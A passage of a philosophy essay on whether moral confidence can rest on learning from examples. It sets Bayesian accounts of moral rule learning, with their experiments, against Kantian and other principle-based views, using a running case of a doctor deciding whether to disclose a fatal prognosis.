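# Can moral confidence rest on learning from examples? Moral empiricism and principle-based ethics

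## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Moral empiricism is the view that people acquire moral knowledge or moral rules from experience of particular cases, such as a kept promise or a betrayed friend. Principle-based ethics holds that general principles explain or determine what is right in each case. Its best-known forms are Immanuel Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. A person can accept parts of both views, but they offer different grounds for trusting a moral judgement. An empiricist has to base that trust on the cases, and nobody encounters all of them. If the trust rests on a principle instead, a person needs grounds for believing the principle and some skill in applying it.

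A thought experiment illustrates the difficulty. A young doctor on a cancer ward has learned how to talk to dying patients by watching senior colleagues she respects. On all twenty occasions when she saw one of them decide what to tell a patient with a fatal illness, the colleague talked about treatment and rest but withheld the prognosis. The patients seemed calm and the families were grateful. Now she has her own patient, a man of forty-five with two children at school. His scan leaves no real doubt that he will die within the year, and he has not yet asked what it showed. Should she tell him? Surveys of doctors have recorded both silence and disclosure as ordinary practice at different dates.

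She may wonder whether twenty cases are enough. She could watch another, or ask about the ones she missed, but there will always be more. She has to speak to the man this afternoon, and she can't tell from the cases themselves when she has seen enough.

She may also notice how similar the twenty cases were. Every patient was over seventy, every family had asked the doctors to say nothing, and all her colleagues trained at the same hospital. Twenty more such cases would make her feel surer but teach her very little about a man who has to make arrangements for his children. The patients' calm is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because she saw them on the ward and not at home a month later, when some may have guessed what they hadn't been told.

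So she might hope to rely on a principle instead of the cases. "Never deceive a patient" would settle the matter quickly, if it is true and if keeping quiet counts as deceiving. "Do whatever is best for the patient" is harder to doubt but much harder to apply. She would also want to know why she should believe either principle. If the reason is that the principle sums up many cases, she will still worry about the number and variety of those cases.

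### Three claims that share a name

Writers use "moral empiricism" and related terms for different claims that are easy to confuse. One is about learning. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols argues that people acquire central features of their moral rules through general-purpose statistical inference. He opposes nativists, who think much of this structure is innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017) use the label in the same sense in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*. People tend to read a new rule as forbidding them to cause an outcome but not to allow it. Ayars and Nichols attribute this tendency to the rules people have already encountered, whereas a nativist would attribute it to an innate bias.

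Another claim is that moral generalisations are justified by comparing cases. David Hume set out a method of this kind at the start of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The inquirer first lists the qualities of character that people esteem and those they blame. Hume thought this list easy to make, because every language has words of praise and reproach, and because a reader can ask himself whether he would like others to ascribe a given quality to him. The inquirer then looks for what the esteemed qualities have in common, does the same for the blamed ones, and so reaches general principles by "deducing general maxims from a comparison of particular instances". Hume contrasted this with laying down an abstract principle and drawing out its consequences. He allowed that the abstract method might be more perfect in itself, but thought it suited human beings badly and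 often led them into error.

Read strictly, Hume's method yields only a psychological account of what people praise. His text gives some support for a stronger reading, because he wanted his readers to reject any system of ethics that lacked a foundation in "fact and observation", and he offered his results as the foundation of ethics. But anyone who treats the method as a way of justifying moral claims needs a further argument that the qualities people approve of deserve that approval.

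The last claim concerns the subject matter of ethics. Kauppinen (2014), in *Ethics and Empirical Psychology*, calls it ethical empiricism and distinguishes a bold version from a modest one. In normative ethics, the bold version holds that moral questions are empirical questions. The modest version holds that empirical results are an important source of evidence about basic moral truths, or about the factual assumptions that moral theories make. Both reject what Kauppinen calls armchair traditionalism, the view that facts enter normative ethics only when someone applies a non-empirical principle to a case or gives practical advice. Suppose a study found that patients who know their prognosis suffer less in their last months. An armchair traditionalist would let a doctor combine this finding with a principle about suffering that no study could establish. A bold empiricist would expect empirical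 findings alone to answer whether the doctor should tell patients their prognosis.

The issue here is whether learning from examples can justify what people learn. Answering this requires keeping claims about learning separate from claims about justification. An example, as the word is used here, is a particular act, person or situation, actual or imagined, from which someone learns what to do. Ethical empiricism is a different issue, because people can learn from examples without any science. Even an armchair traditionalist can learn by comparing imagined cases.

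People can learn a moral rule from examples that do not justify it. On Nichols's account, the learner's evidence consists mainly of what parents or society treat as a violation. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that this may be a poor guide to ethics, so the inference can be rational and the resulting belief still inaccurate. The doctor, for example, may correctly infer from twenty silences that her hospital has a rule against telling, but she wanted to know what she ought to do. Garrett Cullity's *As You Were* (2006) makes the same distinction between normative ethics, which it describes as the study of which moral evaluations people should make and why, and the empirical study of moral judgement.

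A moral disposition can also be supported by examples without having been learned from them. For example, someone could be born with a disposition to keep promises and later find good support for it by comparing cases.

Still, the learning claim has some bearing on justification. Nichols holds that crucial parts of ordinary morality have rational credentials because people reach them by rational inference, and May agrees that this defends common moral distinctions against the charge that they are products of crude emotional reflexes. The doctor's habit of silence would be less trustworthy if it came from a dislike of awkward conversations. Showing that the doctor reached it by rational inference removes that reason for distrust, but a positive reason to trust it would have to come from the quality of the examples.

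### Principles, standards and guides

A moral principle is a general statement about what makes acts right or wrong, or about what to do, and it must have some content. "Any action that is not permissible is wrong" is general and true, but it would not help the doctor, and Pekka Väyrynen sets it aside as trivial in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (2023).

Principles can do two jobs. A standard explains what makes acts right, while a guide helps a person decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in investing is, but it gives an investor little help with daily decisions. "Have a diversified portfolio" would help her far more.

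Utilitarians usually treat the principle of utility as a standard for judging acts: the right act is the one that brings about the most happiness overall. If the principle is correct, telling the patient is right if and only if it produces more happiness than silence, counting the man, his children, the other patients and everyone else the choice affects. The doctor cannot work that out before the afternoon. John Stuart Mill conceded the general point, as Henry Richardson recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), but thought that long experience had produced secondary principles that guide people well enough. So a utilitarian who follows Mill uses the principle of utility as her standard, but decides what to do using secondary principles learned from accumulated cases. If those cases were few or lopsided, the secondary principles will be flawed too.

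Kant seems to have meant his categorical imperative both to guide action and to explain why acts are right or wrong. One formulation requires a person to act only on a maxim, roughly the intention behind an act, that she could at the same time will as a universal law. Another requires her to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. The doctor could test her own maxim: "I will reassure dying patients falsely, to spare them distress." She might notice that if every doctor acted on it, patients would have little reason to believe a reassurance. For Kant, the same imperative also explains why the act is wrong, if it is wrong. She still has to judge how to describe what she is doing, but a principle can be a useful guide even when applying it takes judgement.

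Jonathan Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. As an absolute principle, "lying is wrong" means that every lie is wrong overall, whatever counts in its favour. As a contributory principle, it means that lying makes an act worse, though something else about the act may outweigh that. A doctor who holds that lying counts against an act and that sparing people pain counts in its favour can't tell from these principles alone whether to lie to spare a patient pain, because neither specifies how much its consideration weighs against the other. Much of the disagreement over whether principles can end an inquiry depends on which kind a theory provides.

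### Moral confidence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* begins by distinguishing the moral judgements people make every day from moral knowledge, or at least some justification. The word "confidence" can obscure the difference. In a book by the philosopher Catherine Wilson, the enquirer says that, before she began to doubt her moral opinions, she judged with some confidence that it is in most cases wrong for a police officer to torture a prisoner into confessing. This describes her state of mind, and she goes on to ask whether she was entitled to that confidence.

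Feeling sure of a moral judgement is weak evidence that it is right. Richardson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological work in which people asked to defend a moral intuition often could not give a reason for it. It also cites work in which the order of presentation changed people's judgements about hypothetical cases, even among professional philosophers. The first finding is less troubling, since a person may have good grounds that she cannot put into words. The second is more troubling because nobody thinks that the order in which one hears two stories bears on which act was wrong.

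A high probability of being right is better than a feeling, but it does not by itself justify acting. What a person may act on also depends on the stakes, the time she has and how hard it is to learn more. Suppose the doctor has good grounds for putting the chance that silence is right at nine in ten, but could spend five minutes asking the man how much he wants to know about his illness. Given how much a mistaken silence would harm him, nine in ten does not justify skipping the question. Suppose instead that a patient is bleeding, two treatments are possible, and she thinks it only slightly more likely than not that he would have consented to the one she favours. There is no time to find out. If waiting would be worse than either treatment, she may be fully justified in going ahead, even though the same odds would have been far too low in the first case.

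Moral confidence will therefore mean a justified readiness to hold a moral judgement and act on it. Feeling calm is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Stopping points and completeness

Asking when the doctor has seen enough means asking when she may stop. A provisional stopping point is one at which it is reasonable to stop inquiring and act, though later evidence could change the judgement. Hume's *Enquiry* gives examples. People naturally praise giving money to beggars, he wrote, until they observe that it encourages idleness. The ancients admired the killing of tyrants, until history showed that the practice made princes more jealous and cruel. In such cases people "adjust anew the boundaries of moral good and evil". One may doubt Hume's facts about beggars and still accept his description of how opinion changes. In these examples, experience corrects beliefs about consequences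 but leaves the concern for the public good unchanged. Whether experience can also properly revise a concern of that kind is a separate question.

A final stopping point is a point after which no further learning could properly change the judgement. The word "properly" is needed because people also stop inquiring for bad reasons. For example, a consultant who has refused for thirty years to hear any argument against silence will not change his judgement, even though many things should change it.

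A theory is complete if it gives a verdict on every case. Completeness can be very easy to achieve. A hospital handbook could have a single rule, "Never give a drug that the patient has refused", and a closing line that permits whatever the handbook does not forbid. Such a default is called a closure principle, and it makes the handbook cover every possible act. But the handbook permits the doctor both to tell the patient and to keep quiet, so its verdict doesn't help her decide which to do. She also has no reason yet to believe the handbook.

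It is hard for a richer theory to be complete. Richardson thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will produce a moral theory from which people can calmly deduce what to do in every concrete case. A theory faithful to the complexity of moral life will contain elements that conflict, and its rules for which element takes priority are unlikely to cover every case. Richard Holton has described a position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls principled particularism, on which some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. If this position is right, some principle explains the correct answer to the doctor's question, but no book of principles, however long, would be sure to contain it.

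Even a complete theory could be wrong. Richardson adds that people may overturn a theory because, after reflection, they still cannot accept what it implies about particular cases. A complete theory may therefore be as open to revision as a single judgement.

The doctor can have any of these without the others. Say she asks the man what he wants to know, he says "everything", and she tells him. She had good reason to stop inquiring and act, though she would have acted differently had he asked her to speak only to his wife. She has no theory about the next patient and doesn't need one to decide this case. Her colleague accepts the principle of utility, which in theory ranks every option open to him, but he is still trying to guess how the children will take the news. He has completeness but no reasonable point at which to stop inquiring. Both may also be certain, and rightly so, that it would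 be wrong to hide the diagnosis in order to keep billing for useless treatment. If any moral judgement is final, that one is a fair candidate, but it leaves nearly every other question on the ward open.

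## How people learn moral rules from a few examples

The twenty times the young doctor saw a prognosis withheld on her ward fit the rule "Do not tell dying patients their prognosis". They fit "Do not tell dying patients over seventy" and "Do not tell them if the family objects" just as well. A finite set of examples always fits more than one rule, which philosophers call underdetermination. Rules that fit every example so far can differ on the next case. Further examples eliminate some candidates but never leave only one.

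People often learn moral rules from only a few examples. A girl's parents might object when she hits her little brother, takes his food, locks him out of the house and frightens him with a story. She might conclude that she must not cause him to suffer, or that she must neither cause nor allow him to suffer. Under the broader rule, it would also be wrong to leave him outside after someone else has locked the door. Every act that breaks the narrower rule also breaks the broader one, so her parents' four objections fit both.

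*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research on conversations between parents and young children. This research suggests that children rarely receive explicit instruction about moral rules, and that most of it takes the form of "no!" or "don't!". Yet people grow up treating many moral rules as narrow. For instance, most think they must keep their own promises, but not that they must stop others from breaking theirs.

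### The size principle

In *Rational Rules*, Nichols explains this with Bayesian statistics. The learner starts with several candidate rules and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely she thinks it is before she hears any examples. For each rule, she then works out how probable the examples would be if that rule were in force, and multiplies this by the rule's prior probability. The rule with the largest product is the most probable. She need not do any of this consciously.

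According to the size principle, examples that fit both a broad rule and a narrower rule contained within it favour the narrower one, and each further example of this kind favours it more. May illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, getting a number below 6 each time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they are about 460 times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

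The girl's case works the same way. Suppose the narrow rule covers five kinds of violation, all things she might do to her brother, and the broad rule covers those five plus five kinds of neglect. If each kind a rule covers is equally likely to appear as an example, any one of the five shared kinds has a 1 in 5 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 10 chance under the broad one. A given sequence of four examples from those shared kinds then has a probability of 1 in 625 under the narrow rule and 1 in 10,000 under the broad one. The four examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 2 to the power 4, or 16 to 1.

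Suppose also that the girl began by thinking the broad rule four times as likely, because her parents often talk about looking after one another. Her new odds are:

odds for the narrow rule = 1/4 × (10/5)⁴ = 4

Her odds in favour of the narrow rule have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, or from a probability of 20 per cent to 80 per cent. Two examples would have left her undecided, and seven would have raised the odds to 32:1. She could never become certain of the narrow rule this way, however many examples she saw, but a single example could refute it. If her parents scold her for leaving her brother outside when a friend had locked the door, she has to give up the narrow rule unless she thinks they made a mistake.

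The 16 to 1 figure assumes that the examples are random draws from the violations of whichever rule is in force. Under the broad rule, about half the draws should be cases of neglect, so four draws without one would be surprising. But perhaps the parents react only to what they notice, and hitting is easier to notice than failing to help. They might then have made the same four objections under either rule, in which case the objections would favour neither. A learner who wrongly assumes random draws can therefore become very confident from a skewed sample.

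The sizes of the rules are also uncertain. Nobody knows how many ways there are to neglect a brother, and the number depends on how finely one divides them. With ninety-five kinds of neglect instead of five, a single example would favour the narrow rule by 20 to 1. Without a settled way to measure size, the principle can show which rule the examples favour, but not by how much.

### Experiments with invented rules

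In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues applied the size principle, which comes from research on how people learn words, to moral rules. They argued that it could explain how children learn, from little evidence, to read rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would. Participants in their experiments saw sample violations of a rule and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a post on the blog *Judgment Misguided*, when every sample was an act that caused some outcome, participants extended the rule to other such acts but did not count a failure to prevent the outcome as a violation. They applied the rule to omissions only if the samples had included omissions.

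This fits the size principle, but it would also fit a simple habit of expecting new cases to resemble old ones. A sharper test would vary only the size of the narrow rule. Partington and colleagues ran such a test with 480 adults. In their study, a narrow rule was one that applied to only one group of people. Each participant saw an island with about a hundred inhabitants. On most of the islands, the inhabitants belonged to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule". Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

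The researchers varied how much of the population belonged to the group in the video. If it was half, the numbers are the same as in the girl's case. If it was a fifth, four violations in a row from that group would be a far greater coincidence if the rule applied to everyone, so they are much stronger evidence for a narrow rule.

| Share of the island in the group shown | Evidence for a narrow rule | Broad readings predicted from even prior odds | Broad readings by adults |
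|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | about 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults' judgements moved in the predicted direction. A tendency to tie rules to groups could not explain this by itself, because the two groups behaved alike on every island. But adults chose the broad reading far more often than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone.

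If the share of adults who chose the broad rule reflects how probable a typical adult thought it was, that bias cannot be one fixed prior. To match the results, the prior odds in favour of the broad rule would have to be about 2 to 1 on the 80 per cent island, 10 to 1 on the 50 per cent island and 240 to 1 on the 20 per cent island. It seems more likely that people respond to size, but much more weakly than the formula requires. Some participants may also have doubted that the video showed a random selection of violations.

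The adults' confidence followed the evidence even less closely. They rated on a seven-point scale how confident they were that they knew the rule. The average was 4.38 on the 20 per cent island, where the evidence for one reading was strongest, and ratings on the 50 and 80 per cent islands did not differ reliably from this. The highest average, 5.06, came from an island with only one group, where the four examples could not distinguish a rule for that group from a rule for everyone. Perhaps those participants felt surer because they did not think of another rule.

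Partington and colleagues also tested 120 children aged five to eight. The seven- and eight-year-olds judged much as adults did. The younger children mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the size of the group, although the rules they put into their own words varied somewhat with group size.

### Learned expectations about what rules are like

Learners need some bias to generalise at all, a point Partington and colleagues take from the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum. If a learner gave every logically possible rule the same prior probability, the size principle would lead her to the smallest rule that fits, which covers only the examples. The girl would conclude that her parents forbid exactly those four acts on those four afternoons. Anything more general has to come from her priors, so it matters where she got them.

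A result that Ayars and Nichols report from the 2016 experiments also shows the importance of priors. After a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, participants inferred that the rule was act-based, meaning that it prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it. If the rules had the same relative sizes as in the girl's case, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, which would not overcome prior odds of 4 to 1 against it. So the participants either took the broad rule to be much larger than the narrow one or already expected the rule to be act-based.

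Ayars and Nichols think that people learn from earlier rules to expect a new rule to be act-based. They call such an expectation an overhypothesis, an idea they take from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the usual illustration, someone opens ten bags of marbles and finds that each holds only one colour. She then needs to draw only one marble from an eleventh bag to predict the colour of the rest. Similarly, if nine in ten of the rules a person has met were act-based, she can start with odds of 9 to 1 that the next one is too, and one example will raise those odds to 18 to 1.

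To test this, Ayars and Nichols varied the examples that participants saw before learning a new rule. In one study, some participants first learned three act-based rules and others learned three consequence-based rules, which prohibited allowing an outcome. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In another study, learning three consequence-based rules had a greater effect than learning one. In the last study, participants read examples of either act-based laws or strict liability laws, which a person can break by accident. Those who had read about strict liability were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

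These studies are good evidence that a little experience can shift what people expect of rules. They are weaker evidence about where those expectations came from, since experience could shift an innate leaning in the same way. People seem to favour a narrow reading of what a rule forbids and a broad reading of whom it binds. An overhypothesis could explain both if most of the rules people meet are act-based and apply to everyone, but a theorist who can choose the priors after seeing the results could explain almost anything. Most of the support for the learning account therefore comes from studies that change the evidence and then look for a change in judgement.

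Overhypotheses also affect how many examples a learner needs before she settles on a rule. Someone brought up almost entirely on rules against doing things may accept an act-based reading of a new rule after one example, but need many more before she recognises a duty to help. Her confidence after that one example rests on all the earlier rules, so any bias in them carries over to the new one.

### Acts that no rule mentions

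Even someone who understands every rule she has been taught will meet acts that none of them covers. Most moral teaching doesn't say whether such acts are allowed, so learners have to settle this themselves with a closure principle. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) studied how learners choose between two such principles: Liberty, which allows anything that no rule forbids, and Residual Prohibition, which allows only what some rule permits.

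Nichols and Gaus predicted that the choice would depend on the kind of rule people had learned. They assumed that the teacher knows the whole system and tries to convey it efficiently. Such a teacher would list the prohibitions if nearly everything is permissible, and the permissions if very little is. A learner who hears only prohibitions can therefore infer Liberty, while one who hears only permissions can infer Residual Prohibition.

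Their experiments supported this, and Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated one of them with 80 adults. The participants read about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where an older mouse teaches the others the Rules of Mice, of which there are only two. Half read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. All then rated how permissible it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn, which neither set of rules mentioned, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions.

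What people infer about new acts depends on more than the form of the rules. Nichols and Gaus found that participants who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to infer Liberty, but less so if the new act might cause harm. Age also matters. Stegall and colleagues taught another 40 adults that mice must visit the red barn and the yellow barn. These adults tended to deny that the green barn was forbidden, but 23 of 33 children aged four to six who learned the same obligations said that going to the green barn was not okay. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a later study of 115 adults and 120 children, found that children who had learned only prohibitions were restrictive about new acts until age five.

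Two short rules gave most adults a firm view about the green barn. Their inference is sensible if the teacher had the whole system in mind, as the older mouse presumably did. But the people who wrote the hospital handbook may have forbidden giving refused drugs because of one bad incident, and never thought about prognoses. A doctor who took their silence about prognoses as permission would be making the same inference as the adults in the experiment, without a good reason to trust it.

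### The nativist alternative

Nativists doubt that experience could teach children so much. Their best-known argument is modeled on one from linguistics. According to Phelan's review, John Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* defends John Rawls's suggestion that moral cognition resembles linguistic cognition as Noam Chomsky describes it. Chomsky held that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with part of it. Moral nativists make a parallel claim about subtle distinctions that children draw although hardly anyone explains them, such as the distinction between causing and allowing.

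Nichols replies that children have enough evidence if they use statistical inference. The experiments support a modest version of this reply, because they show that people can infer the scope of a rule from a few violations and change their expectations as the evidence changes. Ayars and Nichols's results would be hard to reconcile with a rigid innate preference for act-based rules, though they could still fit a flexible one.

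Nativists can also object that the learner in this account already has the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a wrong act, as well as a short list of candidate rules. The size principle helps her choose from the list but does not explain where the list came from. Showing that children could learn a distinction statistically does not establish that they do learn it that way. The timing gives some reason for doubt, because Partington and colleagues cite evidence that three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of rules, whereas the children in their own study did not reliably adjust their judgements to group size until about seven. Ordinary morality also includes much more complicated material than ribbons and barns, such as self-defence, duress, negligence and the duty to rescue, and nobody has yet shown that people acquire these from a handful of sample violations.

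The statistical account is a plausible theory of part of moral learning, and some of the priors may be innate. A prior is not trustworthy just because it is innate or learned. The main practical difference between learned and innate rules is how open people are to correction. Nichols thinks different evidence could move people towards more inclusive rules, which would be hard if their rules came from a fixed moral grammar.

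### Exceptions and conflicts between rules

May accepts much of this account, but objects that it leaves out the exceptions to moral rules and what to do when two rules conflict, which every competent adult knows. Parents tell children not to lie, cheat or steal, but rarely explain these complications. May thinks people learn them partly by reinforcement, which means learning from good and bad experiences, and partly by deliberation. For example, a child gradually notices that nobody gets punished for a white lie, and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

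The size principle might account for some exceptions. If parents object to many lies but never to a white lie, each objection makes a narrower rule against harmful lies more probable. Conflicts between rules are harder to learn. A child can learn what counts as lying and what counts as cruelty from separate examples of each, but to learn which rule should give way when the truth would be cruel, she needs cases in which both apply. Ten rules can conflict in 45 pairs, and the right answer for any pair may change with the stakes.

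People distinguish between breaking a moral rule and acting wrongly overall. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, started from the finding that most people think it is acceptable to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of a train to save five. They found the same pattern in versions of these dilemmas with little emotional force, and took this as a sign that people were applying rules. In a further experiment, participants distinguished whether an action violated a moral rule from whether it was wrong all things considered. An account of how people learn rules explains only their judgments about violations.

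More recent work suggests that people can learn how to handle conflicts, although they do so by seeing the consequences of their choices. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each decision before making the next. Over 13 choices they shifted towards whichever strategy had produced better consequences, and many learned something about the strategies in general. This partly meets May's objection, but such learning depends on knowing which consequences are better and on seeing them, and the doctor never found out how her colleagues' patients fared at home.

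May's other main complaint is that the account depends too heavily on what children hear from adults. He points to the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people, which polls found across many ages and religious denominations. No authority had announced that an old rule also covered gay people. May suggests that many Americans discovered that a child or a friend was gay, and could not go on respecting that person's relationship while condemning others like it. They revised their view by looking for consistency among the cases they knew, rather than by correcting a sampling error.

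### Learning a rule and judging it

The girl's odds of 4 to 1 are about which rule her parents enforce. If she only wants to avoid a scolding, she may reasonably ask nothing more, but she could not learn from a hundred more of their objections whether she ought to let her brother in when someone else has locked him out.

Nichols argues that a rule can also be rational in another sense, if it helps people achieve their goals in their circumstances. Nichols thinks act-based rules do well by this test, and that a rule is more likely to last if it is simple, undemanding, in keeping with people's emotions and not seen as unfair. These are advantages, but a rule can serve common goals and last for centuries while treating some people unjustly, especially if they have little say in what those goals are.

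*Learning social rules* considers laws that give men but not women the right to vote. A learner living under such laws would see that only men's votes count, and the size principle would lead her to conclude, correctly, that the law gives the right only to men. The post proposes that she then ask what purpose the right serves. It is hard to think of a purpose that applies to men and not to women, and any proposed one seems as arbitrary as a distinction between people with odd and even birthdays. Asking about a rule's purpose can also expose loopholes, where the rule fails to serve that purpose. But the learner must also decide whether the purpose is a good one, and she cannot learn that from a list of violations.

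Some philosophers and scientists attribute moral intuitions to sophisticated learning systems. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that even if they are right, philosophers may not appeal to an intuition without giving a reason to trust it. Similarly, after four examples, a learner may have good reason to settle on one of the rules that Nichols describes but still need a further reason to think that rule is right.

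## Whether examples can guide action without principles

A learner may try to justify a rule by appealing to a more general principle. Some philosophers think she must already have relied on a principle, because nobody can learn what to do from an example without one. If they are right, examples cannot ultimately justify a moral judgement, because any authority they have would come from the principles that people bring to them.

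The argument runs as follows:

1. To learn what to do from an example, a person has to regard it as a case of acting well or badly.
2. She also has to judge which of its features made it so, since those are the ones to look for in a new case.
3. Observation alone does not settle either matter.
4. Only a general principle can settle them.
5. So anyone who learns what to do from an example already relies on a general principle.

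Suppose that in one of the young doctor's twenty cases, a colleague talked to a dying woman about physiotherapy and left out the prognosis. To learn anything from this about her own patient, the doctor has to think that the colleague did well and have some idea why. Perhaps silence was right because the woman was frail, or because she had said she didn't want to know. The doctor couldn't find the answer even by watching a film of the whole conversation.

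Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that observation alone is enough to guide action. The disagreement is about whether only a principle can supply what is missing, and the answer depends largely on what counts as relying on one. A strict definition requires that the doctor be able to state the principle, while a looser one allows that she might follow it without being able to put it into words, as most people follow the grammar of their language.

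### Kant's argument and Murdoch's reply

Kant thought that trying to derive morality from examples was the worst service anyone could do it, because a person must first judge by moral principles whether an example deserves to serve as a model (*Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, 1785, 4:408 in the standard numbering). He held that people must compare even the Christ of the Gospels with their own ideal of moral perfection, which comes from reason, before they can recognise him as perfect. In his view, examples can encourage people by showing that it is possible to do what morality commands, but they can't supply the moral standard.

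Kant had another reason for distrusting examples. He wrote that every person would have a duty to be sincere in friendship even if there had never been a sincere friend. Someone who could learn only from actual cases might therefore miss a duty because nobody had ever fulfilled it. An empiricist can answer that people who have known friends of varying sincerity can imagine a more sincere one than any they have met. This explains how they get the idea of perfect sincerity, but not why they owe it to anyone.

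Kant still gave examples a role in moral education. In *The Power of Example*, O'Neill (1986) distinguishes two kinds in Kant's work. Some are sketches of possible conduct, such as a shopkeeper's policy of cheating gullible customers, which a student can test against the categorical imperative. Others point to an actual person or deed as a model or a warning. Both kinds sharpen a student's judgement, and Kant compared them to the wheeled frame in which a small child learns to walk. On O'Neill's reading, an adult deciding what to do tests the principle she proposes to act on and does not use examples.

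Kant's argument works well against mere imitation. A junior doctor who copies the consultant because he is the consultant has no reason to think she is acting well. She needs some way to tell good models from bad ones, but it doesn't follow that she needs a principle. She might reject the consultant as a model because she remembers a patient he reassured, who died before making peace with his brother. She would then be judging one example by another. Kant could ask how she knows the reassurance was wrong, but an empiricist could also ask him to justify his principle.

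In *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, Iris Murdoch replied to Kant's remark about Christ. Kant wanted people to turn from Christ to the reason within themselves, but Murdoch feared that someone who looks inward may see only herself, because the self is "such a dazzling object". But she agreed that blind obedience to a person or an institution, which Kant was guarding against, was also a danger. She took both Christ and Reason to stand for a perfection that nobody fully understands, so she thought choosing between them was partly a matter of tactics and temperament.

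If the doctor examines her own maxim of reassuring the dying, she may approve it because she is fond of it. If she thinks instead about a nurse she admires, who sits down with frightened patients and waits for them to speak, she may notice something her maxim left out. Murdoch believed that people often grasp more of a virtue than they can clearly explain, and that they "grow by looking". This is a good reason to think that a learner can learn from a model before she has a finished standard.

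The example alone does not explain how the doctor came to look at the nurse and not the consultant, or what the doctor should learn from the nurse. Murdoch saw the second difficulty. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire had written that to copy a right action is to act rightly, and Murdoch asked what "form" the learner was supposed to copy. The nurse sits down, lowers her voice and touches the patient's arm. A student who did the same with a man who hates being touched would have copied the wrong thing.

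### Socrates and Geach on definitions

Socrates makes a related demand in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is on his way to prosecute his own father, who left a labourer tied up in a ditch to die. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer even when the wrongdoer is his father. Socrates objects that this is only one of many pious acts. He wants to know the single form that makes all of them pious, so that he can use it as a standard for judging whether any act is pious. The request is reasonable here because Euthyphro's example is itself in dispute. His relatives think it is impious for a son to prosecute his father.

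Peter Geach (1966) thought the demand rested on a mistake, which he called the Socratic fallacy. It assumes that a person who knows she is applying a word correctly must be able to give a general criterion for applying it, and that examples are therefore useless for finding out what the word means. Geach replied that people know many things without being able to define the terms they use to express them. The doctor knows that mocking her patient's fear would be cruel, although she might struggle to define cruelty.

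Scholars disagree about whether Socrates made the assumption that Geach criticised. In Plato's *Republic*, at least, he relies on an example. He rejects the definition of justice as returning what one has borrowed, because it would be wrong to return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Everyone present agrees about the weapon, although nobody has yet defined justice.

Geach thought that people need to agree on either examples or a criterion to have anything to discuss. If they agree on clear examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on a criterion, they can use it to judge an example. So his reply helps most where there are clear cases. Euthyphro's prosecution was not a clear case, and neither is the decision the doctor has to make this afternoon. A definition might not help her much either, because colleagues who disagree about whether silence is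 deception will probably disagree about how to define deception.

### Which resemblances matter

Peter Winch, a philosopher influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, gave examples a much larger role. In a passage that O'Neill quotes from *Ethics and Action* (1972), he argued that people can only consider particular cases and "see what we do want to say about them", and that no general rule settles their answer beforehand. In his view, a reader who thinks hard about a well-described case does not need a theory to reach a judgment.

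Winch also did not think that making such a judgement commits someone to judging others the same way. In Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, a naval captain has to decide the fate of a sailor who unintentionally killed an officer by striking him. Winch concluded that he himself could not have condemned the sailor, but he did not infer that the captain was wrong to do so.

O'Neill objects that this leaves out the step from the example to a decision. An actual situation is unlikely to match an example in every respect, and the more detailed the example, the less likely a match becomes. Someone who has reflected on the captain's choice still has to decide whether it bears on the disciplinary hearing she is chairing next week. O'Neill finds it hard to see how she could tell which resemblances matter without principles or a theory. O'Neill adds that Winch himself accepted a weak principle of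 this kind, because he took his judgement about an imagined agent to bear on what he would think it right to do in such a situation. Otherwise, the judgement would have had no bearing on action.

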